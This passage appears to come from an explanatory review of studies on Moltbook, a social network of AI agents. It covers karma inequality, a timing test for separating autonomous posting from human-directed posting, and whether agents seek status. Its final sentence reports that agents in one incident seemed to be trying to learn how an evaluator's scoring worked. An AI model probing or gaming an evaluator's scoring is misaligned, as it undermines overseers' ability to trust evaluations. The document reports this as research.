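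Whether influence became concentrated depends on how it is measured. Zerhoudi and colleagues report a Gini coefficient of 0.935 for karma, where 0 means that all agents have the same amount and 1 means that one agent has it all. But Li and colleagues looked at who attracted comments each day and found that the top agents' share of influence fell sharply after the first few days, and that different agents stood out on different days.

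*Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 between karma and followers and interprets it as agents choosing to follow trusted peers. That leaves about four-fifths of the variation unexplained. The same correlation would also appear if having more followers brought an agent more votes.

### Who is behind the accounts

Even a clear response to karma might come from the people who run the agents. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate autonomous posting from human influence by looking at timing. An agent that follows its schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person can tell it to post at any moment. For each account with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. By this measure, 15.3 per cent of accounts looked autonomous (below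 0.5), 54.8 per cent looked human-influenced (above 1), and the rest were unclear. None of the six viral episodes Li examined, including the agents' supposed claims of consciousness, began with a clearly autonomous account.

The test probably misses many autonomous agents, because an agent can visit on schedule without posting every time. If it posts on each visit with probability *p*, its score will be

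√(1 − p)

An agent that posts on half of its visits scores 0.71 and counts as unclear, even though nobody has intervened. It has to post on more than three-quarters of its visits to count as autonomous. Skipped visits don't easily explain scores above 1, but a 44-hour shutdown during the study may have raised some of them.

An agent that posts at regular intervals may still be pursuing goals that a person chose. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes configuration files in which people set their agents' beliefs, personality and posting rules. A template for the software that runs many of these agents includes the instruction to "earn trust through competence", so an agent that tries to impress others may only be following its instructions. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) lists one prominent account that calls itself "The King of Moltbook" and another whose profile says it is "speedrunning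 Moltbook karma". Both descriptions sound like status-seeking, but a person may have written them.

There is therefore little evidence that deployed agents seek status. In August 2026, the evaluator METR reported that agents in a large incident seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scoring worked, which concerns an evaluator rather than their status among peers.
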